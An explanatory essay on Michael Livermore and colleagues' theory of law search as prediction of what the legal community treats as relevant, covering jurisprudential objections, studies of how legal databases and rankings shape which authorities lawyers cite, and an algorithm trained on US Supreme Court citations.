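# Michael Livermore on algorithmic legal search and its effects on legal reasoning

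## What law search is and what makes a source relevant

Law search is the task of finding the cases, statutes and regulations that bear on a legal question. Lawyers do it before they advise a client or write a brief, and judges and their clerks do it before they write an opinion. They once used printed volumes and indexes, but now they mostly type queries into commercial databases, whose software selects and ranks the documents. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, and Daniel Rockmore, a mathematician and computer scientist at Dartmouth College, have worked with several co-authors to develop a theory of law search and build an algorithm that performs part of the task.

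Livermore came to the subject from environmental and administrative law. Santa Fe Institute's *Let us compute law* describes his partnership with Rockmore as one of several in which Rockmore has applied computer science and network analysis to legal documents. Livermore's curriculum vitae (2024) lists a talk called "Law Search" as early as June 2016. "Bending the Law" (2018) measures how close legal opinions are to one another, based on their wording and citations. A working paper, "Law Search as Prediction", appeared the same year. In 2019 Livermore and Rockmore published *The Law Search Turing Test* as the last chapter of *Law as Data*, a collection they edited for SFI Press. The working paper became "Modeling Law Search as Prediction", by Faraz Dadgostari, Mauricio Guim, Peter Beling, Livermore and Rockmore, which gives the theory in detail. It came out online in 2020 and in print in 2021.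 Its companion for a legal audience, *Law Search In The Age Of The Algorithm* (2020), by Livermore, Beling and colleagues, grew out of a symposium at Michigan State University. Its abstract presents relevance as a sociological phenomenon that leads lawyers to converge on a shared set of materials.

### How lawyers search

An authority is a legal source that a lawyer or judge cites to support a proposition. Some authorities bind a court. For example, a US Supreme Court decision on the Constitution binds every other American court. Others, such as a ruling from a neighbouring state or a respected treatise, can only persuade. American judges cite authorities at nearly every step of an opinion, so each opinion refers to older ones, and later opinions may refer to it.

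Introductory courses in legal research often still begin on paper. A student places the question in a category of the index published by West, reads the cases listed there, and follows their citations to earlier cases. The student can also use *Shepard's Citations* to find later decisions that cite a given case. Dadgostari and colleagues suppose that teachers keep these largely outdated tools because they give students a mental picture of what searching involves. Westlaw and Lexis, the leading commercial databases, now let users search the index, citations and full text from one search box. The University of Virginia School of Law (2022) also describes a shift in queries from elaborate strings of Boolean connectors (such as AND and OR) to plain-English questions.

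A legal search tool returns a ranked list, and the ranking depends on who built the tool. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, compared the results of six legal databases and attributed the differences to the six groups of people who wrote the algorithms.

Few lawyers stop at the first list of search results. They open a document, notice a citation or a term of art, and follow it to another document. Dadgostari and colleagues call the resulting series of documents a search chain, and they illustrate it with a question about what limits the Constitution permits on federal judges' sentencing discretion. A keyword search might turn up *Sumner v. Shuman* (1987), about a statute that made the death penalty mandatory for a prisoner who committed murder while serving life without parole. Its citations and vocabulary lead to *Lockett v. Ohio*, about a law that narrowly restricted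 which mitigating facts a sentencer could consider. (The paper dates *Lockett* to 1987; the Supreme Court decided it in 1978.) From there the searcher moves to *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), another death penalty case, and then to *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), in which the Court upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for a drug crime.

A searcher needs more than the citations printed in each opinion. They can lead from *Sumner* back nine years to *Lockett*, but the searcher must use an index of later citations or run a new query to get from *Lockett* to *Eddings*, which was decided four years later. The Court ruled against the state in these three cases, so a lawyer who stopped at *Eddings* might conclude that the Constitution always requires a sentencer to weigh mitigating facts. The last step, to *Harmelin*, corrects that conclusion, because the Court declined there to extend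 the requirement from death sentences to prison terms.

Which cases the chain reaches also depends heavily on where it starts. All four cases concern punishment under state law, and three concern the death penalty. The chain never reaches *United States v. Booker*, the 2005 decision in which the Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, though that case answers the lawyer's question far more directly. Dadgostari and colleagues use the example to show how a searcher moves, so the omission is not a serious fault in their paper, though it would be in a brief.

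In their account, the searcher stops when finding the next authority, which is probably less relevant than the last, would take more effort than it is worth.

### Why search belongs to legal reasoning

In 1990 the computer scientist Edwina Rissland set out a research programme for artificial intelligence and law in which researchers would represent legal knowledge such as cases, rules and arguments, work out how to reason with it, and write programs that use it. Dadgostari and colleagues observe that this leaves out the step of finding the cases and rules that matter, which has to come before reasoning with them. The section on citation tasks in *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of tests for language models, also places search after a lawyer has turned some behaviour into a legal question and before anyone interprets the law that answers it.

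*Legal Positivism as Legal Information* (1997), by Schauer and Wise, gives a reason to treat legal search as more than necessary, dull clerical work. Schauer and Wise asked what, if anything, makes legal decisions different from other public decisions, and considered four candidates: special methods of reasoning, special procedures, a shared professional culture, and different information. They doubted that method or culture made much difference once one controlled for everything else, but allowed that procedure might. They thought the difference most likely lay in information. In their view, law is a "limited domain", in which judges and the lawyers who argue before them draw on different sources from those that other officials use. For example, the fact that a respected former president did something is a good argument in many settings, but a lawyer who cited Harry Truman as authority in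 an appellate court would sound odd.

If lawyers think much as other people do and differ mainly in the materials they reason from, then whatever selects those materials also shapes their reasoning, and a change in how they are selected changes the law. Schauer and Wise drew a similar conclusion about the technology of their own day, which they thought was gradually blurring the line between law and everything else. They noted that as recently as 1970, three specialist publishers supplied the overwhelming bulk of what lawyers consulted. By the 1990s, a lawyer could reach nonlegal material by typing the name of another online library instead of walking to another building.

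That makes the premise a matter of fact and of degree. Schwab's reply from the same year, *Limited-Domain Positivism as an Empirical Proposition*, stresses that Schauer and Wise had turned a philosophical doctrine into an empirical claim about the information that legal decision-makers use, which could turn out to be false. The American Legal Realists of the early twentieth century held that judges often decide on grounds of policy or psychology and look for authorities afterwards, and that there are enough cases and statutes to make almost any result look justified. Livermore has conceded something similar, telling the University of Virginia School of Law that the reasoning in an opinion may not reflect the judge's real rationale.

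On the Realist view, a search tool would have less influence over who wins, but it would still affect the reasons judges publish, which later courts treat as law. Search is therefore worth studying even if much of Realism is true, though the case is weaker than on Schauer and Wise's premise.

### Relevance as a prediction about other lawyers

Computer scientists usually grade a search tool on precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the tool returns. Suppose a collection contains 20 opinions relevant to a question, and the tool returns 10 documents, 6 of them relevant. Its precision is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent, and its recall is 6 out of 20, or 30 percent. If the tool instead returns 40 documents, 14 of them relevant, recall rises to 70 percent and precision falls to 35 percent. A lawyer who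 fears missing the one case that would defeat the argument will accept the longer list.

Neither number means anything until somebody has decided which 20 opinions are relevant. Researchers in information retrieval generally ask people to judge relevance and look for agreement. But people can mean several things by "relevant". The information scientist Tefko Saracevic distinguished, among other senses, being about the right topic, telling the reader something new, and being useful for the task at hand. Dadgostari and colleagues build on the last of these. They define a document as legally relevant exactly when the dominant legal community understands it as containing information that bears on the question. In practice, this means that lawyers can use it as a basis for argument.

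Under this definition, a source's relevance is distinct from its subject matter. A newspaper history of capital punishment covers the right topic for the sentencing question but gives a lawyer little support for an argument. An old contract case that shares hardly a word with the dispute may be relevant if lawyers habitually argue from it in disputes of that kind. Relevance here is a social fact, like the value of a banknote, because it depends on what a group of people accept and can't be determined from the document alone.

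Searchers have reason to care what the group accepts because other members of it will judge the sources they find. If an employer wants to change some workers' break times and the workers object, the employer's lawyer looks for the contract terms, statutes and cases that best support the change. The lawyer also looks for the best authority on the workers' side, to prepare a response. Both searches are for sources that a judge would find binding or persuasive, since other sources won't help the client. The judge, or a clerk on the judge's behalf, then searches for authorities that a reviewing court will accept, since that court can reverse the decision. Because the searcher at each level is guessing what someone else will treat as relevant, Dadgostari and colleagues conclude that law search is a form of prediction.

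Dadgostari and colleagues model their account on Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who in "The Path of the Law" (1897) identified the law with "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". *The Descending Trail* (1997), a centenary lecture on the essay, discusses this prediction theory alongside Holmes's other famous device, the "bad man", who cares nothing for morality and wants to know only what will happen if the courts catch up with him. Dadgostari and colleagues keep the form of Holmes's sentence but change the object of prediction from what courts will do to which materials they will examine.

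This may misrepresent Holmes. Luban (1997) argues in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* that later generations distorted much of Holmes's essay by reading standard positivist and realist ideas back into it. The theory of search uses the textbook account of Holmes but does not require that account to be accurate.

This theory is more modest than Holmes's because it concerns which sources are relevant rather than how courts will rule. Two lawyers can agree on which cases matter and still disagree about who should win. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey of language models in law, treats predicting an opinion's citations and predicting a court's judgment as separate tasks. The theory is also easier to check, because judges publish their citations and an algorithm can try to predict them.

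Citations are only a partial record of relevance, though. A judge who needs support for a familiar proposition may have dozens of suitable cases and cite only one. *LegalBench* limits its citation tasks to sentences that quote an earlier case and cite a single source, because when many cases could support a sentence, it is hard to show that a model's answer is wrong.

### The objections of Hart and Dworkin

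The English philosopher H.L.A. Hart made the best-known objection to Holmes in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Holmes's bad man wants to avoid a penalty, but many other people, including judges, follow the law because they think they ought to. A theory based on predictions leaves out this "internal" point of view. It also gives judges little help, since they can't learn how to rule from a forecast of how judges rule.

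The objection also applies to search. A judge who finds a neglected statute and concludes that it governs the case is making a claim about the statute. If told that most lawyers would never have thought of it, the judge may well answer that they have missed something.

Hart's objection challenges only part of the definition, because Hart also thought that law rests on social fact. For Hart, what counts as valid law in a country depends on a "rule of recognition" that its officials share, which Schauer and Wise prefer to describe as a cluster of practices. So a follower of Hart could agree that relevance depends on what the legal community accepts, and deny only that its members apply their own standards by predicting what other members will do.

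That step looks weakest at the top of the hierarchy, where judges have no higher court to predict. Dadgostari and colleagues answer that a final court still looks ahead. It wants lower courts to follow its precedent and later judges to leave it alone, and both are likelier if it cites authorities they respect. This motive is plausible, but it partly reverses the relationship between relevance and citation, because a powerful court can make a source relevant by citing it. Something similar happened in England, even below the highest court. By convention, English courts did not accept living authors as authorities. Schauer and Wise recount that in 1945 and 1946 English judges relied on Arthur Goodhart, a living Oxford professor, and that the practice changed over the following forty years. Anyone forecasting citations in 1944 would have left Goodhart out, correctly by the standards of the day.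 When judges change what the community accepts, predictions based on past practice miss the sources that the change makes relevant.

A deeper challenge comes from Ronald Dworkin, who held, like Lon Fuller and John Finnis in their different ways, that nobody can say what the law is without some moral reasoning. On this view, predicting judges, however accurately, is a different activity from legal reasoning. Two of his favourite cases show what this would mean for search. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a man had killed the person whose will named him as heir. The New York statute on wills, read as written, gave him the property, but the court refused to let him have it, on the principle that no one may profit from his own fraud. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a car buyer had signed away warranty rights, and New Jersey's existing rules made the waiver conclusive. The court set it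 aside, citing unequal bargaining power.

Schauer and Wise think *Henningsen* is a much harder case than *Riggs* for anyone who sees law as a limited domain. The principle in *Riggs* was already part of the law, so a thorough searcher could in theory have found it. On Schauer and Wise's reading, the principle in *Henningsen* had no legal standing in New Jersey until the court used it. A searcher who asked only what the dominant community then considered relevant to warranty waivers would have found the rules that the court was about to override. Only someone who thought the waiver unfair would have seen that something else was relevant.

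Dadgostari and colleagues fairly reply that Dworkin's own account is incomplete. Dworkin assumes that all law is in some way relevant to every legal question, and he imagines a judge with unlimited mental capacity who can consider all of it. Real judges have limited time and help, so any theory meant for them needs some way of choosing what to read, and legal philosophers have written very little about how to choose. But this gap in Dworkin's account doesn't show that the profession's habits are the right way to fill it.

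Their main reply to both philosophers is that they take the external view, which Hart distinguished from the internal view of a participant. They are observers, like an economist or historian who explains what judges do without taking part. On this view, a claim about which sources lawyers treat as relevant is true or false whatever one thinks of the lawyers. They accept that the theory cannot determine which authority is "truly" relevant to a question, and they leave that to jurisprudence.

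For a study of how lawyers behave, this seems to me-too-free ground on which to stand.

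## How search tools affect which authorities lawyers agree on

If a source's relevance depends on what the legal community accepts, it matters how much its members agree. Dadgostari and colleagues use "convergence" to mean the degree to which different searchers with the same question end up with the same sources. Two opposing lawyers who build their briefs around the same six cases have converged, even if they interpret all six differently. If each lawyer instead relies on six cases the other didn't use, neither has prepared an answer to the other's authorities, and the judge has to decide which set governs.

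According to Dadgostari and colleagues, convergence tends to fall as the body of law grows, because searchers have more documents to choose from. It rises when lawyers share search habits, such as starting from the same treatise, and when missing a source has serious consequences, since lawyers then work harder to guess what others will find. Information systems can raise or lower convergence. A printed index sends everyone with a warranty question to the same page, while a search box that responds to each person's wording may lead them to different sources. The researchers do not say how large these effects are.

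Lawyers can converge on the same authorities even if they search differently. The same lawyer may follow a different search chain on another day because one document loaded slowly. No one directs the process centrally. Westlaw, Lexis and the American Law Institute's Restatements, which summarise whole fields of law, give lawyers some common reference points, but most of the agreement comes from many people searching separately.

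### Whether a source that is hard to find is less relevant

Dadgostari and colleagues conclude from their definition of relevance that a document is less relevant if normal search methods rarely turn it up, because other lawyers are then unlikely to treat it as relevant.

*Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) is a good test of this claim. The US Supreme Court struck down laws that made the rape of a child a capital crime, partly because so few American jurisdictions had such laws. Neither the parties nor the justices had noticed that Congress made it a capital crime under military law in 2006. A blogger on military justice pointed this out within days, the *New York Times* reported it, and Louisiana asked for a rehearing. The Court refused, adding a footnote that the military penalty did not affect its reasoning. Kuh (2008), in *Electronically Manufactured Law*, suggests that researchers had come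 to depend on a database called "All Federal Cases", which left out military cases. That can only be part of the explanation, because everyone missed a statute and an executive order, which are not cases.

Before the blog post, a lawyer predicting what the other side would cite could safely have ignored the military statute, so the claim holds in that sense. But once people saw the statute, they treated its absence as a mistake, and nobody suggested that it had only just become relevant. Lawyers evidently also judge relevance by what they would accept if shown it, and a source can meet that standard even if it is hard to find. It seems better to say that search methods determine which relevant sources lawyers use.

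That is still a good deal of influence, and commercial algorithms give it to a few companies. Law schools taught the old methods openly, and anyone could look at the printed index. Companies keep their search algorithms secret and change them frequently, as the ABA Journal's *The New Normal* points out. When a company changes its ranking, it changes what is easy to find for all its customers at once.

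### How a ranking can keep itself in place

Many search tools use citations to rank cases. Mart describes how several worked in 2017. Ravel took into account how many cases cited a decision and which ones. Casetext included citation counts in its formula, and Lexis Advance boosted landmark cases. This is sensible because a judge's citation is evidence that a case is useful. But citations also depend on which cases the judge and the lawyers happened to see.

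Suppose two decisions, *Adams* and *Baker*, support the same proposition equally well, and each year 100 lawyers cite one of them for it. The search tool lists *Adams* first for a trivial reason, perhaps because the opinion uses the search terms once more than *Baker* does. Sixty lawyers cite the first result, and forty read on and cite the other. The company then trains its tool on those citations, so *Adams* stays on top. After five years, *Adams* has 300 citations and *Baker* has 200. If *Baker* had used the search terms more often than *Adams*, the totals would be reversed.

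Suppose lawyers then begin to treat the citation count itself as a sign of authority, and the number citing *Adams* rises from 60 in 100 to 90 in 100. The chance that two lawyers picked at random cite the same case rises from 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²) to 82 percent (0.9² + 0.1²). Convergence has increased, although nobody has found a better case.

The figure would also be 82 percent if *Adams* were plainly the better decision and 90 lawyers in 100 had compared the two and preferred it. A measure of convergence can't distinguish these situations, but an experiment could if it hid the citation counts and showed half the lawyers *Baker* first. If 90 percent of that half still cited *Adams*, they would be choosing on the merits, whereas if most cited *Baker*, they would be following the order of the list.

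Agreement that comes only from the ranking still has some value when two cases are equally good, because judges know the case everyone uses and opponents expect it. It causes problems when *Baker* turns out to contain an exception that matters, or when a court issues a better decision that starts with no citations.

The strength of the effect in practice depends on how much a case gains from being listed first. The 60 percent in the example is made up. Mart cites a 2013 analysis of Google in which the top result drew 33 percent of search traffic and the first page 92 percent. Lawyers have more reason than most web users to read past the top results. Real tools also take account of wording, date and court, which gives newer and less popular cases a chance to rank well.

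Citation counts can also bring in cases that have little to do with the question. When Mart searched Lexis Advance in 2013 for "right to receive information", a concept in free speech law, the first two results were *Celotex v. Catrett* and *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*. Both concern when a court may decide a civil case without a trial, and they are among the most cited decisions in American law. The boost for landmark cases probably put them there. Neither was in the top results when Mart repeated the search in 2016.

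### What six databases returned for the same search

Mart expanded that search into a 2017 study of six databases: Casetext, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Lexis Advance, Ravel and Westlaw. Mart limited each search to reported cases from a particular federal jurisdiction, so all six tools searched nearly the same documents. Research assistants ran 50 keyword searches in each database and examined the top ten results, 3,000 in all. They judged each case against a short statement of the legal problem and counted it as relevant if it might help enough to deserve a closer look.

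On average, about 40 percent of the cases appeared in only one database's top ten, and another 25 percent appeared in two. Only about 7 percent appeared in all six. The share of relevant results also varied:

| Database | Relevant results in the top ten (%) | Relevant results in the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 67.0 | 77.6 |
| Lexis Advance | 57.0 | 64.4 |
| Fastcase | 44.7 | 49.2 |
| Google Scholar | 44.6 | 46.0 |
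| Ravel | 40.5 | 43.8 |
| Casetext | 39.7 | 45.0 |

Mart could only speculate about why the two oldest companies did best, but they had long-established classification systems, large collections of commentary and decades of records of users' searches. The percentages are also less exact than they look. When all five assistants judged the same searches, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. And a database that returned two essential cases and eight useless ones would score worse than one that returned eight marginal cases and missed both essential ones.

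The study measures search results, not the briefs lawyers might write from them. Lawyers who start from different lists may still reach the same cases by following citations, so the small overlap doesn't prove that users of different databases cite different law. It does show that the choice of database changes which cases a lawyer starts from. A change to the algorithm can do the same. Between the 2013 and 2016 searches, Lexis Advance replaced seven of its top ten cases, although all seven replacements were already in the database in 2013.

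Mart regards much of this variety as useful. Law librarians like to stock several treatises on a subject because each gives only one author's view of the law, and Mart recommends searching several databases for the same reason. This advice does not fit well with the idea that a source is less relevant when it is hard to find. On that view, a helpful case would be less relevant if only one database listed it, but for Mart such a case is a reason to run the extra search. Companies may reduce the variety by buying one another; for example, LexisNexis bought Ravel in 2017.

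### Whether electronic research changed how lawyers frame a question

In a 2008 article, Kuh argued more broadly that the move from print to electronic research would change the legal theories lawyers choose. Print researchers chose a topic in West's index before they saw any cases, then interpreted each case using the labels West's editors had given it. Kuh argued that electronic researchers rely less on the index to find theories and interpret cases, and that they see more opinions and different ones.

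Kuh drew on psychological research about labels, categories and confirmation bias to predict greater "diversity in framing", meaning that lawyers would differ more in the legal theory they apply to the same facts. For example, a lawyer whose client fell on a broken stair might once have gone straight to the index entry for landlords and tenants. A full-text search for the stair could suggest negligence, building codes or consumer protection instead. Kuh also predicted that lawyers would pursue more weak cases and marginal arguments, which Kuh called "tilting at windmills".

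Judges mostly choose among the theories lawyers present, so a wider range of theories would give judges more power. Lawyers also act as gatekeepers by declining hopeless claims. Kuh thought courts might need to adjust the limits on lawyers to discourage hopeless claims without punishing thoughtful attempts to change the law.

One reply is that the cases have not changed. Kuh quotes the law librarian Robert Berring, who warned against exaggerating the effect of technology because the new format had not altered the basic function of the materials. Mart's article suggests further reasons for doubt. Many lawyers never used publications organised by West's index. Law schools still divide subjects in much the same way (contracts, for instance, into formation, interpretation, performance and breach), so students learn similar categories even if they never open the index. The index also still influences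 electronic results, because Westlaw's search tool draws on it.

These replies weaken the claim that lawyers have escaped the old categories, but they don't show that framing stayed the same. Kuh's argument is a prediction based on psychology, not a measurement of briefs. Kuh and Stefan Krieger later studied how people do legal research, and Mart reports that one researcher entered ten different searches in seven minutes while trying to find a case on a particular principle. That supports the idea that electronic searchers take varied routes, but it doesn't show whether they arrive at different theories.

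Kuh was also writing before plain-English questions became the usual way to search. When lawyers wrote their own keyword searches, their different choices of words could lead them to different authorities. A tool that interprets an ordinary question and ranks the answers makes more of those choices for them. Electronic research may therefore have first reduced lawyers' agreement on authorities and then begun to restore it, but Kuh's and Mart's work can't show whether this happened.

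### The Wikipedia experiment

The best evidence that how easily judges can find a case affects whether they cite it comes from Ireland. For *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (2024), Thompson, Luo and colleagues had law students and academics write Wikipedia articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. They paired decisions that came from the same year and area of law and had similar citation records, then published one randomly chosen article from each pair and held back the other. Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases at the time, so the 77 new ones stood out.

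Chance decided which articles went online, so the quality of the decisions could not explain a later gap in citations. The decisions with articles gained about 0.12 more citations a month than the others, a 23 percent increase over the earlier average of 0.52. This overall result is shaky, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 even if the articles had no effect.

The result is much stronger for the High Court, which hears witnesses and establishes the facts. Thompson and colleagues found that its citations to decisions with articles rose by 66 percent, far more than chance would explain. They found no clear effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. Time pressure is a plausible explanation, since the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. But the trial did not vary workload,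 and the courts differ in other ways.

The experiment also provides evidence about reasoning. Thompson and colleagues had written summaries of all 154 decisions, so they could check whether later judgments resembled the published summaries more than the unpublished ones. They found that the published wording influenced the judges' wording. They could not tell whether judges read Wikipedia themselves or picked up its language from lawyers or press reports, because they had no access to the lawyers' court filings.

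This is close to the experiment that would separate *Adams* from *Baker*, except that Thompson and colleagues varied whether a free summary existed rather than a case's position in a list. They followed most of the articles for only about seven months, during a pandemic that reduced the number of judgments. The comparison also doesn't show whether judges added these citations or cited them in place of other cases, which would matter for convergence. Even so, it shows that a source can gain authority in a busy court because someone made it easier to find and understand.

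### Language models and the range of authorities

Citations in American law were highly concentrated before lawyers had language models. *GuRE* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the top 1 percent of passages in federal precedents receive 18 percent of all citations, while 64 percent receive only one. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because certain passages set out tests that courts must apply repeatedly. A language model could add to it if the model were better at finding frequently cited passages than rarely cited ones.

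*GuRE* gives some support to that worry. It describes a language model that rewrites a lawyer's query before the search begins. The method worked better when more of the passages in the test were frequently cited, while conventional search models trained for the task showed the opposite pattern. But it beat those models in every test, including the ones with many rarely cited passages, so a lawyer who switched to it would probably find more of both the obscure and the famous passages.

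Other models may favour recent law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models on questions about statutes, including what the law was before an amendment. Models with web search did much better on recent questions about pre-amendment law than on older ones, though the paper calls its overall evidence for a bias towards recent law mixed. It leaves open whether the result extends to systems based on precedent. If it did, lawyers might converge on newer cases instead of the established ones that citation counts favour.

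*GuRE* measures how well a search method finds passages, and *Asking For An Old Friend* measures answers to legal questions. Neither examines whether lawyers who use language models cite a narrower range of authorities. A researcher could test this by randomly choosing which lawyers get access to a tool, as Thompson and colleagues did with the Wikipedia articles, and comparing the citations in the two groups' briefs.

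### Writing with the machine

Livermore described a future form of legal research in *The Lawyer in Your Computer*, a UVA Law podcast episode from when IBM's question-answering system Watson was the leading example of AI for lawyers. A lawyer would describe a legal matter without mentioning any law, and the machine would return authorities that might be relevant. The lawyer would keep the useful ones, revise the description and submit it again. The system might also use the firm's records of similar matters. Eventually, the lawyer would be "cowriting a legal memorandum or a brief with the machine", and it would be almost impossible to tell their contributions apart.

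Much of this has happened. In March 2025, Gao announced in *Enhancing Legal Research with Domain-Adapted Semantic Search* that the non-profit Free Law Project would add semantic search, which matches meaning as well as exact words, to its case law database, CourtListener. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that language models were in use across legal practice by October 2026, most visibly in research. General-purpose models can now draft a memorandum from an ordinary request, which is sooner than Livermore expected. He thought AI would need narrow, well-defined tasks for longer than the lifetimes of the law school's students.

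Language models still need a search tool to find authorities reliably. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 21 language models on identifying the authorities cited in judicial opinions without access to a database, and all scored below 7 out of 100. For now, the cases in a jointly written memorandum depend heavily on which database the model is connected to and how that database ranks results.

In Livermore's version, the lawyer also checks the authorities at every round. Some lawyers and litigants skip that step. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Courts have also punished people for citing cases that don't exist.

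When lawyers write with a tool that suggests cases, their citations become harder to learn from, even if every citation is real and accurate. If a lawyer accepts a case the tool suggested and a judge then cites it, the public record looks the same as if both had searched independently and agreed. A company that trains its next tool on that record will treat some of its old tool's suggestions as the profession's judgment.

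## The search algorithm and its tests against judges' citations and law students

Dadgostari and colleagues also trained an algorithm on judges' citations, but they used US Supreme Court opinions from 1946 to 2005, before lawyers had language models to suggest cases. They deleted every citation from an opinion and gave the algorithm the remaining words, which they call a citation-free legal text. The algorithm returned a fixed number of opinions that the text might cite, and the researchers checked these against the deleted citations.

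The algorithm starts from a source document, so it models only the steps of a lawyer's search that come after the first query.

### Measuring the distance between opinions

The algorithm measures how close any two opinions are using a method from "Bending the Law", the group's 2018 paper. The method combines three matrices, which are tables with a row and a column for every opinion. The first records which cases each opinion cites, the second which later opinions cite it, and the third how similar its text is to that of every other opinion.

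The text comparison uses a topic model, a statistical method that describes each document as a mixture of subjects inferred from words that occur together. If "confession", "counsel" and "interrogation" often appear in the same opinions, the model may group them into one topic, and it might describe a given opinion as 60 percent that topic and 40 percent another. The model ignores word order, so "the union sued the employer" and "the employer sued the union" get the same description. Dadgostari and colleagues use similar wording as a proxy for several of the tools that lawyers use, because they assume that opinions with similar words also turn up together in keyword searches, under the same index headings and in the same treatises.

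The researchers give each matrix a weight of one third and add the three. The sum describes a random walk by an imaginary reader. At each step, the reader is equally likely to move to a case that the current opinion cites, a later opinion that cites the current one, or an opinion with similar wording. If the current opinion cites ten cases, the reader has a 1 in 30 chance (1/3 × 1/10) of following the citation to any particular one. The distance between two opinions depends on how readily such a walk connects them. Google's original ranking algorithm, PageRank, used similar mathematics.

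If a text has no citations to or from it, only its wording connects it to the collection. The walk can move from the text to opinions with similar wording, then continue along citations. The algorithm can therefore find an old case that shares very few words with the text, provided that similar opinions often cite that case.

### Three search strategies

The simplest strategy, proximity, returns the opinions nearest to the source text. It can miss issues when an opinion deals with several. If an opinion is mostly about a confession but also decides a point about the Court's jurisdiction, the ten nearest opinions may all be confession cases, leaving no authority for the jurisdiction point.

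The covering strategy divides the list among a set number of issues. For the first case on each issue, it looks for an opinion that is close to the source text but far from the cases it has already chosen. For the next case, it looks for one that is close to the others on the same issue but far from both the cases on other issues and the source text. Requiring distance from the source text may stop the search from drifting back to the document's main subject. The strategy also favours cases that other opinions cite often, which the researchers treat as a sign of quality.

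Dadgostari and colleagues describe this rule in words, but their printed formula selects the case with the lowest score, which would favour rarely cited cases and cases close to those already chosen. This is probably a misprint, because the formula for their third strategy selects the highest score.

The third strategy, which they call adaptive, learns how to divide the list. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to choose those that earn higher rewards. At each step it can start a new issue, add a case chosen mainly for its citation count, or add one chosen mainly for its distance from other documents. The reward is 1 for adding a case the Court cited, −0.1 for adding one the Court did not cite, and 0 for starting a new issue.

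The program keeps an estimate of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, it computes a new estimate by adding 60 percent of the old one to 40 percent of the sum of the reward and the best estimate for the next situation. Suppose the old estimate is 0.5 and the best next estimate is 0.8. If the Court cited the chosen case, the new estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.8), or 1.02. If it did not, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.1 + 0.8), or 0.58. For the first 2,000 practice runs, the program picks an action at random one time in five, so that it tries options it would otherwise ignore. It phases this out over the next 3,000 runs.

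The penalty for wrong cases does not change which list scores highest. Every list has ten cases, so a list with *h* correct cases scores *h* − 0.1 × (10 − *h*), or 1.1*h* − 1, which rises with the number of correct cases.

Dadgostari and colleagues compare the adaptive strategy to a law student who learns what to cite by studying what experts have cited, but the program learns much less than such a student. Its record of its situation consists of four counts: the cases chosen so far, the issues opened, and the cases chosen for the current issue under each of the two weightings. The record includes nothing about what the cases say. Once trained, the program therefore follows the same schedule, such as two cases on each of five issues, for every source document in a given field of law. The source text affects which cases fill the schedule, but the program cannot spend longer on an issue, as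 a lawyer could after reading *Harmelin* and realising that it changes the answer.

### Predicting the Supreme Court's citations

Dadgostari and colleagues took the opinions from CourtListener and kept the 9,575 full decisions from 1946 to 2005 that contained at least one citation. They counted only citations to other Supreme Court opinions from the period, and found an average of 12 per decision and a maximum of 121. They sorted the decisions into ten fields of law by computer, trained the adaptive strategy on nine tenths of each field, and tested all three strategies on the rest. The algorithms could suggest only opinions older than the source document.

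| Strategy | Precision, 10 results (%) | Recall, 10 results (%) | Precision, 20 results (%) | Recall, 20 results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 13 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Covering | 16 | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Adaptive | 19 | 7 | 18 | 15 |

In a list of ten, proximity found about 1.3 of the cases the Court had cited, covering found 1.6, and adaptive found nearly 2.

All three are far better than chance. Lists of ten cases drawn at random from the collection would include about one correct case per 80 lists (10 × 12 / 9,575 ≈ 1/80). For a decision in the middle of the collection, drawing only from earlier opinions roughly doubles that rate, but the adaptive strategy still does about 75 times better. Dadgostari and colleagues understate their result when they call chance "an order of magnitude lower", because they assume in a footnote that an opinion cites 100 of 10,000 cases, about eight times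 the real average.

The researchers acknowledge that chance is a very low bar. Opinions containing the word "interrogation," for example, unsurprisingly tend to cite *Miranda v. Arizona*. The researchers treat proximity as the more serious baseline because it resembles established methods of information retrieval.

Even that comparison leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. The researchers conclude from it that Supreme Court opinions tend to draw on several areas of law, so a good searcher has to explore more than one. But the covering strategy, unlike proximity, divides the list among issues and also favours frequently cited cases. Citation counts have a weight of four fifths in its scoring formula, so its lead might come mostly from recommending those cases. The adaptive strategy can also choose between two weightings, so its further gain might not come from dividing the list better.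 A fourth strategy that combined proximity with citation counts would have helped to separate these explanations.

The recall figures are also puzzling. Finding 1.9 of 12 citations would be a recall of about 16 percent, but the table lists 7 percent. An average of percentages can differ from a percentage calculated from averages, but this gap is large. Finding 1.9 citations with 7 percent recall would fit opinions that cite about 27 cases each. Dadgostari and colleagues do not explain the difference.

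The researchers also report that the adaptive strategy chose the most cases per issue in sentencing (3.3) and the fewest in securities and corporate law and in bankruptcy, property and credit (both 1.4). They suggest that specialised fields might have more citations per issue, but the low figure for bankruptcy, which is specialised, doesn't support this. The figures for all ten fields equal ten divided by a whole number of issues (three for sentencing, seven for bankruptcy), which is what one fixed schedule per field would produce. The researchers sensibly don't claim that the pattern would hold beyond their data.

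The test is too harsh in one respect, because judges often cite only one of several suitable cases. Some of the eight "wrong" cases in a typical list might have served just as well, but nobody checked how many. *LegalBench* later adapted this evaluation for language models, using 55 sentences from federal appeals court opinions published in 2023. The quotations in those sentences gave the models some of the source's exact words, which the Supreme Court test did not do by design.

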